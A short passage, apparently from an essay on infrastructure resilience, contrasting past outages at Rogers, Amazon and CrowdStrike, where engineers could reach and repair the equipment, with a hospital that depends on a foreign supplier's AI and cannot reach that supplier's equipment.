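Engineers also still had the knowledge to make the repairs. Rogers employed people who understood its routers, and Amazon's engineers could work out an unwritten procedure. If those people had retired, their successors could have reached the equipment by a separate route but would not have known how to repair it.

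The companies also owned the equipment, or at least knew where it was and could send someone to it, just as technicians went to the computers that CrowdStrike's update had crashed. A hospital that relies on a foreign supplier's AI cannot send anyone to the supplier's equipment as a last resort.
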